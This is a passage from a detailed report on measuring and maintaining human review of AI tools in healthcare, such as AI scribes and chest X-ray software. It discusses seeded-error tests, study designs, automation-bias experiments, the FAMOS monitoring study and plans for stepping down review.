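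Independent reviewers may disagree as well. *One note in three* (2026), a count of errors in the notes of three AI scribes, cites a developer's preprint by Bergman and colleagues. In that preprint, clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. If it raised many false alarms, they noticed a larger share. A panel could settle a sample of the disputed notes by checking them against the recordings.

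Severity is even harder to judge consistently. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a physician on the research team graded ten missing facts that software had classed as critical. The physician agreed that one was critical when grading blind, and that six were after reviewing the cases with more context. A hospital that measures catch rates for serious errors should give its graders the full consultation and have at least two people grade each error.

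### Seeded errors

Planting errors removes most of the uncertainty about which drafts are wrong and lets testers choose how common errors are. If one draft in ten contains a planted error, a test with 139 errors needs 1,390 drafts instead of 6,950, and the reading takes about 104 hours. If one in five does, the test needs 695 drafts.

The measured catch rate depends on which errors the testers plant. Suppose doctors catch 80 per cent of invented symptoms and 30 per cent of omissions. A test with equal numbers of both would give a catch rate of 55 per cent. If three-quarters of the scribe's real errors are omissions, the catch rate in ordinary work would be 42.5 per cent. The hospital can correct for this if it reports the catch rate for each type of error separately and uses a shadow run to measure how often each type occurs.

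Testers may be more tempted to skip omissions than any other type of error, because omissions are awkward to plant. They also seem harder to detect, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a way to test for them, although its reviewers were AI systems. The researchers removed single facts from clinical notes and kept a verified complete version of each note for comparison. One common automatic scoring method ranked the faulty note below the complete one 89 per cent of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 57 per cent when it was an omission, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

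In some of the notes, the deleted fact still appeared elsewhere in different words, and the AI judges did no better than chance on these. A doctor who approves such a note may not have missed anything, so testers have to check that each planted omission removes the information. They can use the complete versions of the notes to measure wrongful overrides.

Frequent errors can also change how people look for them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 users of a platform on which people compete to label medical images. The users looked for blast cells, which can be a sign of cancer, among white blood cells. A third of the images were test items with known answers, and users received feedback on them and could win prizes. Among the remaining images, 20 per cent showed blast cells throughout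 the experiment.

When 20 per cent of the test items also showed blast cells, users missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the blast cells among the other images and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15 per cent of the normal cells. When half the test items showed blast cells, users missed fewer blast cells among the other images and raised more false alarms, even though those images were as before. These users were labelling images rather than checking an AI's work, and they may have learned from the feedback. Still, a hospital that plants errors in a tenth of its drafts should expect both *c* and *f* to be higher than in ordinary work. It could plant errors in 4 per cent of drafts at some clinics and 12 per cent at others to measure the effect of the rate.

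A laboratory study that Epping and colleagues reanalysed suggests that the difference can be large. Students who knew that only 10 per cent of the images showed blast cells missed 51 per cent of those images. At an AI error rate of 2 per cent, errors would be rarer than blast-cell images were in that study.

A catch rate also depends on how much time the review procedure allows for checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures from company accounts against the original statements. It caught about a third of the seeded errors when it could look up only one line, and all of them with nine lookups. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people, but it illustrates why a pilot that gives doctors ten minutes per note can't predict what they will catch in two.

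Planting errors in live use also requires a safe way to withdraw them. The scribe could keep the original draft and show the doctor an altered copy. When the doctor signed the copy, the software would immediately reveal the planted error, restore the original and prompt the doctor to review it afresh. The copy would never enter the patient's record. Until the doctor had signed the original, the software would block prescriptions, referral letters and anything else that draws on the note. If the withdrawal failed, the note would stay unsigned.

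Even then, a doctor may later remember the planted detail as true. The hospital should exclude urgent cases and test the withdrawal on invented patients first. It could also avoid the problem by planting errors only in old notes that doctors reread in a separate session, though they may read more carefully there than between appointments.

### Allowing for differences between reviewers

Suppose eight doctors each review 50 wrong drafts, which makes 400 observations. If some doctors are consistently more careful than others, each new draft from the same doctor adds less information than a draft from a new doctor would. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between reviewers. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate, is

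1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer. With *m* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.1, it is 5.9. The 400 observations are worth about 400/5.9, or 68 independent ones. For a catch rate near 90 per cent, the margin of error is therefore about 7 percentage points rather than 3.

Recruiting more reviewers is usually better than having each one read more drafts, because extra drafts for the same reviewers soon stop helping. As *m* grows, the number of effective observations from *k* reviewers approaches *k*/*ρ*, so eight doctors can never provide more than 80. To reach the equivalent of 139 independent errors, the hospital could recruit 17 doctors with 50 wrong drafts each or 27 doctors with 10 each. The second option takes 270 wrong drafts instead of 850.

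Errors can also cluster. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians had 80 chances in total to catch an error, but there were only four different errors. According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors sufficiently, which implies a catch rate of 25 to 35 per cent. The rate might have been quite different with four other errors. A pilot should therefore use many different seeded errors, even if each reviewer sees only a few of them.

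### Choosing a study design

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a checklist for allergies, doses and invented symptoms raises the catch rate. The cheapest design is a before-and-after comparison, which measures the same doctors without the checklist and then with it. But doctors also gain experience with the scribe over that time, and the developer may update the software, so a change in the catch rate may not be due to the checklist.

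Answers may also improve simply because reviewers get a second attempt. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases on the same day, first without AI and then with it. The researchers acknowledge that the study had no crossover and no washout period to let the effects of the first round fade. The CORA experiment has the same weakness, so some of its physicians might have corrected their answers on a second look without any help.

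A parallel-group design gives the checklist to half the doctors, chosen at random, while the other half work as usual, so both groups experience the same software updates and the same winter rush. But if doctors share an office, those with the checklist may talk about it, so the hospital may have to assign whole clinics instead. The groups also need to be large, because a few unusually careful doctors can distort a comparison between small groups.

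In a crossover design, each doctor works for one period with the checklist and one without, in random order. Comparing doctors with themselves makes the estimate much more precise. With eight doctors, 50 wrong drafts each, a catch rate near 60 per cent and *ρ* = 0.1, the margin of error for the difference is about 23 percentage points if four doctors use the checklist throughout and four never do. If all eight read 25 drafts each way, it falls to about 9, provided that careful doctors outperform the others by the same amount with and without the checklist. The drawback is carry-over, because a doctor who has used the checklist for a month will probably remember what was on it, so a later period without it isn't a true comparison. A crossover therefore suits aids that doctors can't memorise, such as automatic highlighting of doubtful sentences, better than it suits training.

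A hospital that intends to introduce the checklist everywhere can use a stepped-wedge design. All clinics start without the checklist, and each month another clinic, chosen at random, begins using it. Between the first and last switches, some clinics have the checklist and others don't, so analysts can separate its effect from general changes over time. Staff often find this fairer than a permanent control group. However, the design takes longer than a parallel-group trial, and the analysis depends on assumptions about how catch rates would have changed without the checklist. A trial with only five or six clinics may not be very informative.

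In all these designs, testers can compare the doctors' results with those of the AI alone only if they keep the original drafts and have someone assess them. This takes little extra work because the drafts already exist, and it exposes no patient to an unreviewed note.

### Experiments with professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, ran a much larger experiment on human oversight and discrimination. The AI Act relies on human oversight to protect against harms such as discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, and an earlier conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the method and results in detail.

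First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay money that someone had lent them. These people served as the applicants in the next stage, for which the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

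Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean ignoring the advice. This weak influence still changed the pattern of choices. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality did not fall. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

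The EU Policy Lab, the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The experiment supports the first conclusion for reviewers who have only a warning to guide them. It is weaker evidence that people defer to machines. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to algorithms, since most would have earned more by always following the AI. The payment may also have affected the result, because it rewarded picking the best performer, and participants may have thought the discriminatory AI was better at that.

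Catch rates are of little use for measuring discrimination. Nobody can tell whether a single choice of a man over a woman was an error, so testers have to compare the choices of whole groups, as the Joint Research Centre did. The professionals in its study worked alone, had little money at stake and faced no rejected applicant, manager or lawsuit. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The result in a real bank could therefore depend heavily on what the employer wants.

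Randomised trials of medical advice come closer to a test with seeded errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a physician belonged to.

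Physicians offered unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the difference on the other three averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

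The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another experiment that suggests it is worse. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved unaided.

The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, which is generous for a busy clinic, but they had no patient to question or colleague to ask, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Half the recommendations contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Some physicians may have grown suspicious after noticing the first error. If so, the loss from each error would be greater where errors are rare.

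Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

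Most of this randomised evidence comes from written cases rather than live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. It also covers diagnostic advice more often than drafts that someone has to approve. A doctor who reads an AI scribe's note already knows what the patient said, so has less reason to defer to the software.

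### Where reviewers improve results

Review works best when the AI makes many errors and reviewers can recognise them. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. With so many errors to catch, a few needless changes hardly matter. The same reviewers might achieve little with a modern AI scribe that makes few errors.

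In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. If they had fixed every error they disagreed with, and replaced every correct rating they disagreed with by a wrong one, their review would have reduced errors only when the AI was wrong more than 18.5 per cent of the time. But the experts often disagreed with the AI without changing their own ratings, so a pilot should record both what reviewers notice and what they do about it.

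Giving reviewers evidence to check can also help them catch errors or mislead them. In the CORA experiment, physicians judged whether the passages cited by the system supported its answer. In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When physicians found none of the passages convincing, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported CORA, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, but Chanda and colleagues make a plausible case that a relevant-looking source can replace scrutiny instead of encouraging it. *AI Consilium* cites a separate experiment in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy even when it came with visual explanations.

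Warnings about specific cases seem more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the scores and lights from the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The physicians received both aids together, so it is unclear which one helped. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also do harm, so a hospital that adopts such a system should plant some errors that the warning models miss.

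A second reader is the more traditional remedy. If each of two doctors catches 60 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of correct notes, and they work independently, together they catch 84 per cent and spoil about 2 per cent. With 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, that leaves about 23 wrong notes, compared with 18 after one doctor and 20 after none. The total rises because the second doctor spoils more correct notes than they fix wrong ones. Two doctors are also likely to overlook the same errors, so the combined catch rate is probably below 84 per cent. It would be better for the second doctor to check the first one's changes against the recording, and to read unchanged notes only when there is reason to doubt them.

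The strongest argument for human review may be that people know things the AI doesn't. HIIG, a German research institute that studies the internet and society, argues that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews believed they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than the AI. Neither source measures how often this extra knowledge leads to a better decision, and the experiments above mostly exclude it by giving the person and the AI the same written information.

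A hospital using an AI scribe can measure how much a reviewer's ability to catch errors depends on having been at the consultation. It could give the same draft notes, with errors deliberately inserted, to the doctor who saw the patient and to a colleague who did not, without giving either of them the recording. If the first doctor catches many more errors, the review depends on having been there, and the hospital should be wary of handing the task to someone else or leaving it until the end of the day.

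## Monitoring reviewers over time

A catch rate describes the reviewers, workload and version of the AI that were tested, all of which can change within months. Suppose doctors at the hospital catch 80 per cent of wrong drafts during the pilot. A year later a quarter of them have left, and their replacements, who never had the training, catch 40 per cent. The average has fallen to 70 per cent, although nobody has become less careful. Longer clinics would leave less time for reading drafts, and a software update could replace invented symptoms with omissions, which seem harder to notice.

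The doctors who stay may change too. After several hundred good drafts, they know that careful reading rarely finds a problem and may start to skim. The hospital could repeat the pilot every year, but it would be cheaper to look for signs of change in data from everyday work. Newton's Tree built FAMOS to do this.

### The FAMOS study

Newton's Tree installed the FAMOS dashboard at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and at NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. The dashboard tracked the inputs and outputs of two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays, and how often staff agreed with the outputs. The X-rays came from the hospitals' archives, so the results affected no patients. Each hospital processed its own images and shared only summary data.

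The MHRA's report on the AI Airlock's pilot phase described an interim analysis. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues published the final results in September 2026 in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Their paper refers only to "site 1" and "site 2", but its descriptions of the readers match the MHRA's accounts of Leeds and Glasgow respectively.

To check inputs, FAMOS converts each image into a list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays from Leeds, and 90 per cent of those had quality problems, such as poor positioning or an implant. The researchers set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the scores, so FAMOS would flag a little under a tenth of almost any collection of images, and the number of flags means little by itself.

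To monitor the AI's outputs, FAMOS uses the patient's age and sex to predict how likely the AI is to report each abnormality. It then adds up the evidence, case by case, that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved, and raises a signal when the total crosses a limit. It raised four signals at Leeds, three for one product and one for the other. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so the signals probably reflect chance or differences between patients that age and sex don't capture. There are no such results for Glasgow because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract Glasgow's too late.

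The test of agreement is the most relevant part for oversight. Four readers at each hospital reviewed the AI's output for 180 X-rays, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They could accept an output, which meant agreeing with every finding in it, or reject it and give a reason. In Leeds, three of the readers were reporting radiographers (radiographers trained to interpret images) with more than ten years' experience, the fourth was a trainee radiologist, and all four read in dedicated daytime sessions. Glasgow's readers were all senior trainees who had passed their fellowship exams and could report X-rays independently. They fitted the sessions around clinical duties, sometimes at night or in the early morning.

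| | Leeds | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays processed by FAMOS | 898 | 564 |
| Decisions by the four readers | 720 | 720 |
| Estimated agreement at the start | 72% | 70% |
| Change in the log-odds of agreement per session (95% interval) | −0.010 (−0.066 to 0.046) | 0.074 (0.012 to 0.137) |
| p-value for the change | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Agreement was stable in Leeds. In Glasgow, estimated agreement rose from about 71 per cent in the first session to 83 per cent in the tenth, or about two more acceptances out of 18 per session.

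This rise is less certain than the p-value suggests. The statistical model lets readers start at different levels but assumes that all four change at the same rate. In their individual charts, though, one reader accepted more outputs over time, one accepted fewer, and two showed no sustained trend. The MHRA had warned that a single reader might account for the overall result. Even if the change in Glasgow was real, the study can't explain why Leeds was different, because the two groups differed in profession, experience and working hours.

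The sample sizes in the MHRA's report differ because they refer to different parts of the study. The automated monitoring was planned to cover nearly 3,000 patients and in the end covered 1,462 X-rays. The 180 reports in the summary are the outputs that each of the eight readers reviewed, for a total of 1,440 decisions.

Published accounts also differ on what happened in Glasgow. The summary of the MHRA's report says the pilot identified a pattern of over-reliance at one hospital, and lists fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience level as contributing factors. The case study in the same report uses the weaker wording "may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias". In Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds*, Haris Shuaib, the chief executive of Newton's Tree, writes that one site "showed higher automation bias". Shuaib is also an author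 of the final paper, in which Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish automation bias from justified trust without knowing which outputs were right, so the MHRA's summary overstates the result.

### What a rising agreement rate can mean

If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer, who accepts every correct output and rejects the rest, agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who accepts everything agrees 100 per cent of the time, so only 5 percentage points separate perfect review from no review. If the AI improves or the cases become easier, and its accuracy rises to 97 per cent, the perfect reviewer's agreement also rises to 97 per cent and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

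Real reviewers make both kinds of mistake. If *p* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate, the agreement rate is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *c*).

The table shows three ways agreement can rise from 93 to 95 per cent. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that every wrongful override turns a correct output into a wrong one.

| Situation | AI right | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Agreement | Wrong after review |
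|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 80% | 3% | 93% | 3.9% |
| Reviewers miss more errors | 95% | 40% | 3% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Reviewers spoil fewer correct outputs | 95% | 80% | 1% | 95% | 2.0% |
| The AI improves or the cases get easier | 97.5% | 80% | 3% | 95% | 3.4% |

The same rise in agreement could mean that errors after review have increased by half or that they have fallen by half.

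Some of these explanations are unlikely for Glasgow. The software did not change, and all four readers saw the same 180 X-rays but not in the same sessions, so a run of easy cases would not have reached everyone at once. The readers may have checked less carefully, or learned what the AI was good at and stopped rejecting correct outputs.

The readers may also have become more lenient about minor findings. Accepting an output meant agreeing with all of it, so a reader who agreed with each of ten independent findings 97 per cent of the time would accept only 74 per cent of outputs. Readers who let doubtful findings pass when they made no difference to treatment would raise agreement with little risk to the patient.

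An expert panel could have narrowed this down by establishing the right answers for the 180 X-rays at each hospital, so that the researchers could compare catch rates in early and late sessions. *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, a product description on the UK government's website, gives a rise in agreement as one sign of automation bias. Such a rise is better treated as a reason to check some outputs.

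### Other signals

Participants in an AI Airlock workshop in February 2026 discussed whether shorter review times or less feedback from clinicians might indicate falling engagement. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, they thought both measures could be useful but needed careful interpretation, because many other things affect how clinicians behave. The MHRA's programme report also mentions edit depth (how much of a draft the reviewer changes).

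Review time is most informative when it is very short. A doctor who signs a 400-word note after five seconds can't have read it. A long review is weak evidence of careful reading, since the doctor may have taken a phone call. A moderate fall in review time may be what the hospital paid for. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study of four commercial systems in which AI cut reading times by 6 to 17 seconds per case for some radiologists, without improving their accuracy. Their managers could not have judged from timing data alone whether the faster readings were just as careful.

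Averages can also hide important lapses. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on a study by Taib and colleagues in which AI suggestions changed how readers searched images only when the suggestions were false. The riskiest case was when the AI wrongly found nothing, because readers might then search less thoroughly. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and readers spend a quarter less time on those, the average review time falls by just over 1 per cent, which would be very hard to notice on a dashboard.

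Edit depth has a similar weakness, because edits become rarer when the AI improves and more common when a new doctor prefers different wording. The hospital could count only changes to doses, diagnoses, allergies and other content that affects care. If 2 per cent of drafts are wrong and doctors catch 80 per cent of those, the hospital should see about 16 such corrections per 1,000 notes. A long run with far fewer would deserve investigation, though the scribe might have improved.

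The hospital can measure the catch rate directly by seeding errors. It needs about 80 seeded errors in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent, ignoring clustering. If eight doctors share them over a quarter, each will see ten, or fewer than one a week, which is probably too few to change how they read.

Second readings of approved outputs can show whether reviewers catch real errors, but these are rare. If 2 per cent of drafts contain an error, a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent raises the share of notes with a missed error from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Detecting this change would take more than 5,800 second readings in each period. Second readings are more useful for learning what kinds of error reviewers miss, so that testers can plant realistic ones.

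Few hospitals have staff to spare for monitoring. Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) and found that limited resources were a problem everywhere. A hospital could track agreement, review time and edits continuously, since software can record them automatically. It could then plant a batch of errors once or twice a year, and whenever one of those measures changes.

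### Setting alarm thresholds

Someone still has to decide how large a change should trigger action. The MHRA described this as an unresolved challenge in the FAMOS project, because there was no clear method for setting the thresholds.

FAMOS tracked each reader with a cumulative sum chart, which adds up the differences between actual and expected agreement. With an expected rate of 70 per cent, each acceptance adds 0.3 and each rejection subtracts 0.7. The total stays near zero while a reader agrees at the expected rate, but if the reader accepts increasingly often, it rises and eventually crosses a limit.

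None of the eight readers crossed a limit, but this is only weak reassurance. After 180 cases, a reader with a steady rate of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing within about 12 points of zero. A reader whose agreement rose in line with the Glasgow average would finish at about 13, so three months of data are barely enough to distinguish a change of that size in one reader from chance.

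Tighter limits would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms, and staff who investigate enough false alarms may start to ignore real ones. For the charts of the AI's outputs, Luis and colleagues set each limit to give about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If a product reports 20 abnormalities, a hospital that monitors each for both increases and decreases has 40 charts and should expect about two false alarms even when nothing has changed.

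A statistical limit also doesn't show how much change is dangerous. To judge that, the hospital could decide what share of outputs, *t*, it will allow to contain missed errors. If the AI's error rate is *p*, reviewers must then catch at least 1 − *t*/*p* of the errors. With *t* at 1 per cent, they must catch 80 per cent of errors when *p* is 5 per cent, 50 per cent when it is 2 per cent and 90 per cent when it is 10 per cent. The hospital should set a lower *t* for serious errors than for minor ones.

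The right threshold for reviewers depends on how well the AI is currently performing, which can change. The MHRA reports that Octopath, a tool that looks for cancer on tissue slides, had a sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) of about 91 per cent, which varied notably from week to week. Hospitals can ask suppliers for recent figures. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* lists questions to ask suppliers about post-market surveillance.

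### Human oversight as a changing safeguard

The MHRA's report on the second phase of the AI Airlock concludes that treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control may be inadequate. It suggests that manufacturers relying on human review should monitor whether the review remains meaningful and reassess it when its effectiveness changes, as they would with other risk controls.

Only part of this conclusion has been measured. TORTUS AI reported a precision of 0.989 for its scribe's notes on real data. Workshop delegates suggested the decline in scrutiny, but nobody measured it among TORTUS users.

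Delegates raised the same concern about Safe Summarisation, the NHS tool for discharge summaries, whose users can edit each summary and rate its quality. The AI Airlock tested the tool on synthetic data, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*. The tests therefore could not show how clinicians' habits change in everyday work. In the MHRA's account of the workshop, delegates attributed over-reliance to the software, the clinical environment and workflow pressures rather than to personal failing. They held manufacturers responsible for designing products that support real review.

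The MHRA's conclusion is sound even without proof that reviewers grow careless, because staff turnover, heavier workloads and software updates are enough to make an old catch rate unreliable. The NHS gives the example of an update that replaces a tool's language model with a newer version. The new version might make fewer errors, but reviewers would have no experience of the kinds it makes.

The AI Airlock's results don't show how fast vigilance declines. Experiments such as those with mammograms show that wrong advice can mislead people within a single session, but not whether the effect grows over months or years. The readers in the FAMOS study saw 18 X-rays about every nine days, far less exposure than in daily use. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess write that future studies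 will be important for understanding how people's interactions with AI change in real use.

Reviewers who rarely work unaided may get worse at recognising errors over the years, even if they remain attentive. The MHRA includes this deskilling among the problems that existing usability standards don't fully address. The FAMOS study could not detect deskilling because its readers always saw the AI's output.

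To measure skill loss, a hospital would need to test staff before introducing the AI, then give them a few comparable cases to read unaided every six months or so. Colleagues who don't use the AI could take the same tests, since scores might also fall for unrelated reasons. If the AI users' scores fell further than their colleagues', the hospital could schedule regular work without the AI.

### Staff privacy and working to the metric

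Monitoring reviewers also means monitoring employees. In the system described in *Newton's Tree's Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, manufacturers see only anonymised trends and regulators see only combined ones, while the hospital can look at detailed data. But in a group of four, colleagues could probably work out who "Reader 2" is. The paper also suggests that the dashboard could help investigate a patient's complaint that a clinician relied too heavily on AI. Doctors who know this might reasonably see the dashboard as a disciplinary tool.

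Individual results are also a poor basis for judging people. Suppose eight doctors are each shown ten planted errors in a quarter, and all have a true catch rate of 80 per cent. Each has a 12 per cent chance of missing four or more, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one doctor will miss that many by chance alone.

Analysts need individual data because one person can distort a group's average, but they can use codes instead of names. The hospital could give managers results for whole clinics and show individual results only to the doctor concerned. It should tell staff in advance who can see the data, what would justify identifying someone, and how long it will keep the records. Glasgow's lost data are a reason to keep records for longer than 30 days, but a permanent list of every doctor's misses would be hard to justify.

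Reviewers may also start aiming for the metric instead of checking outputs carefully. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with 95 per cent of them, and managers treat that agreement rate as proof of careful reading. A reviewer who rejects one output in 20 at random will match the rate but catch only 5 per cent of errors. If the caught errors were corrected but every rejected correct output was replaced with a wrong one, 9.5 per cent of outputs would be wrong after review, compared with 5 per cent without it.

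Other targets have similar problems. A minimum review time encourages people to leave drafts open while they do something else, and a target for edits encourages cosmetic changes. Seeded errors are harder to game, but staff may learn to recognise them if they all look alike. The hospital should base the seeded errors on errors from real use, change them regularly and keep the results out of pay and performance reviews.

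## Reducing human review in stages

Editing a note took 4.5 minutes on average in the simulation mentioned earlier. At that rate, doctors would spend 7,500 hours a year checking 100,000 notes. A hospital whose AI scribe rarely makes mistakes may therefore want to reduce review in stages. Doctors first read every draft before it enters the record, then a random sample, and finally only the drafts that the software or a colleague has flagged. The hospital decides beforehand what evidence it needs for each reduction and what would make it return to an earlier stage.

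Suppose 200 of the 100,000 drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 60 per cent of those they read. If doctors read every draft, 80 notes with serious errors enter the record, compared with 188 if they read a random tenth. After even the first reduction in review, patients depend almost entirely on the AI's accuracy, so the hospital needs to know the error rate in the original drafts rather than in notes that doctors have already corrected.

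If doctors read only the flagged drafts, they will learn nothing about errors in the rest, however well they check. If the software flags 5,000 drafts containing 150 of the 200 serious errors, the other 50 are among the 95,000 drafts that nobody reads. The hospital should therefore keep reading a small random sample of unflagged drafts for as long as it uses the scribe.

### What a run without errors proves

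If a share *p* of drafts contains a serious error and the errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* drafts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small *p*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors a year at that rate, in 100,000 cases |
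|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Finding no serious errors in 250 cases is weak evidence that the true rate is far below the limit, though it may be. An AI that makes a serious error in one case in 200, which would be 500 a year in this service, has a 29 per cent chance of making none in 250 cases. A service of this size handles 250 cases in less than a day and 3,000 in 11 days, so it has little reason to rely on only 250.

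The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *c*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nc*). With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the error rate could still be as high as 2 per cent after reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases. The hospital could estimate *c* by planting errors during the full-review stage.

Results for small groups of patients are much less certain. If 25 of the 250 patients are over 80 and none of their notes contains a serious error, the upper limit for that group is about 11 per cent. The hospital could keep full review for such groups until it has enough cases, and reduce review for everyone else.

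A plan must also specify what happens after a failed attempt. If the hospital restarts the count after each serious error, even an AI that errs in one case in 200 will produce a clean run of 250 after about 500 cases on average. The hospital should count every case, including those from failed attempts.

Demanding no errors can be too strict in a long run. An AI with a true rate of one serious error in 10,000 cases has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one in 3,000. The hospital could instead extend the run to about 4,750 cases and allow one serious error, which gives the same upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the error rate. The same AI would then have only about an 8 per cent chance of failing.

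### Conditions for stepping down and going back

The table shows a possible plan for the scribe if the hospital tolerates one serious error per 1,000 drafts. The plan would also need a looser limit for minor errors, and examples of serious and minor errors so that reviewers grade them consistently.

| Stage | What doctors read | Condition for the next stage | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
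| Full review | Every draft, before it enters the record | At most one serious error in 4,750 drafts, and enough cases in each named patient group | Not applicable |
| Sample | A random 10 per cent | At most one serious error in another 4,750 drafts | Three serious errors in a month's sample |
| Flagged cases | Flagged drafts and a random 5 per cent of the others | None | Two serious errors in a month's random sample |

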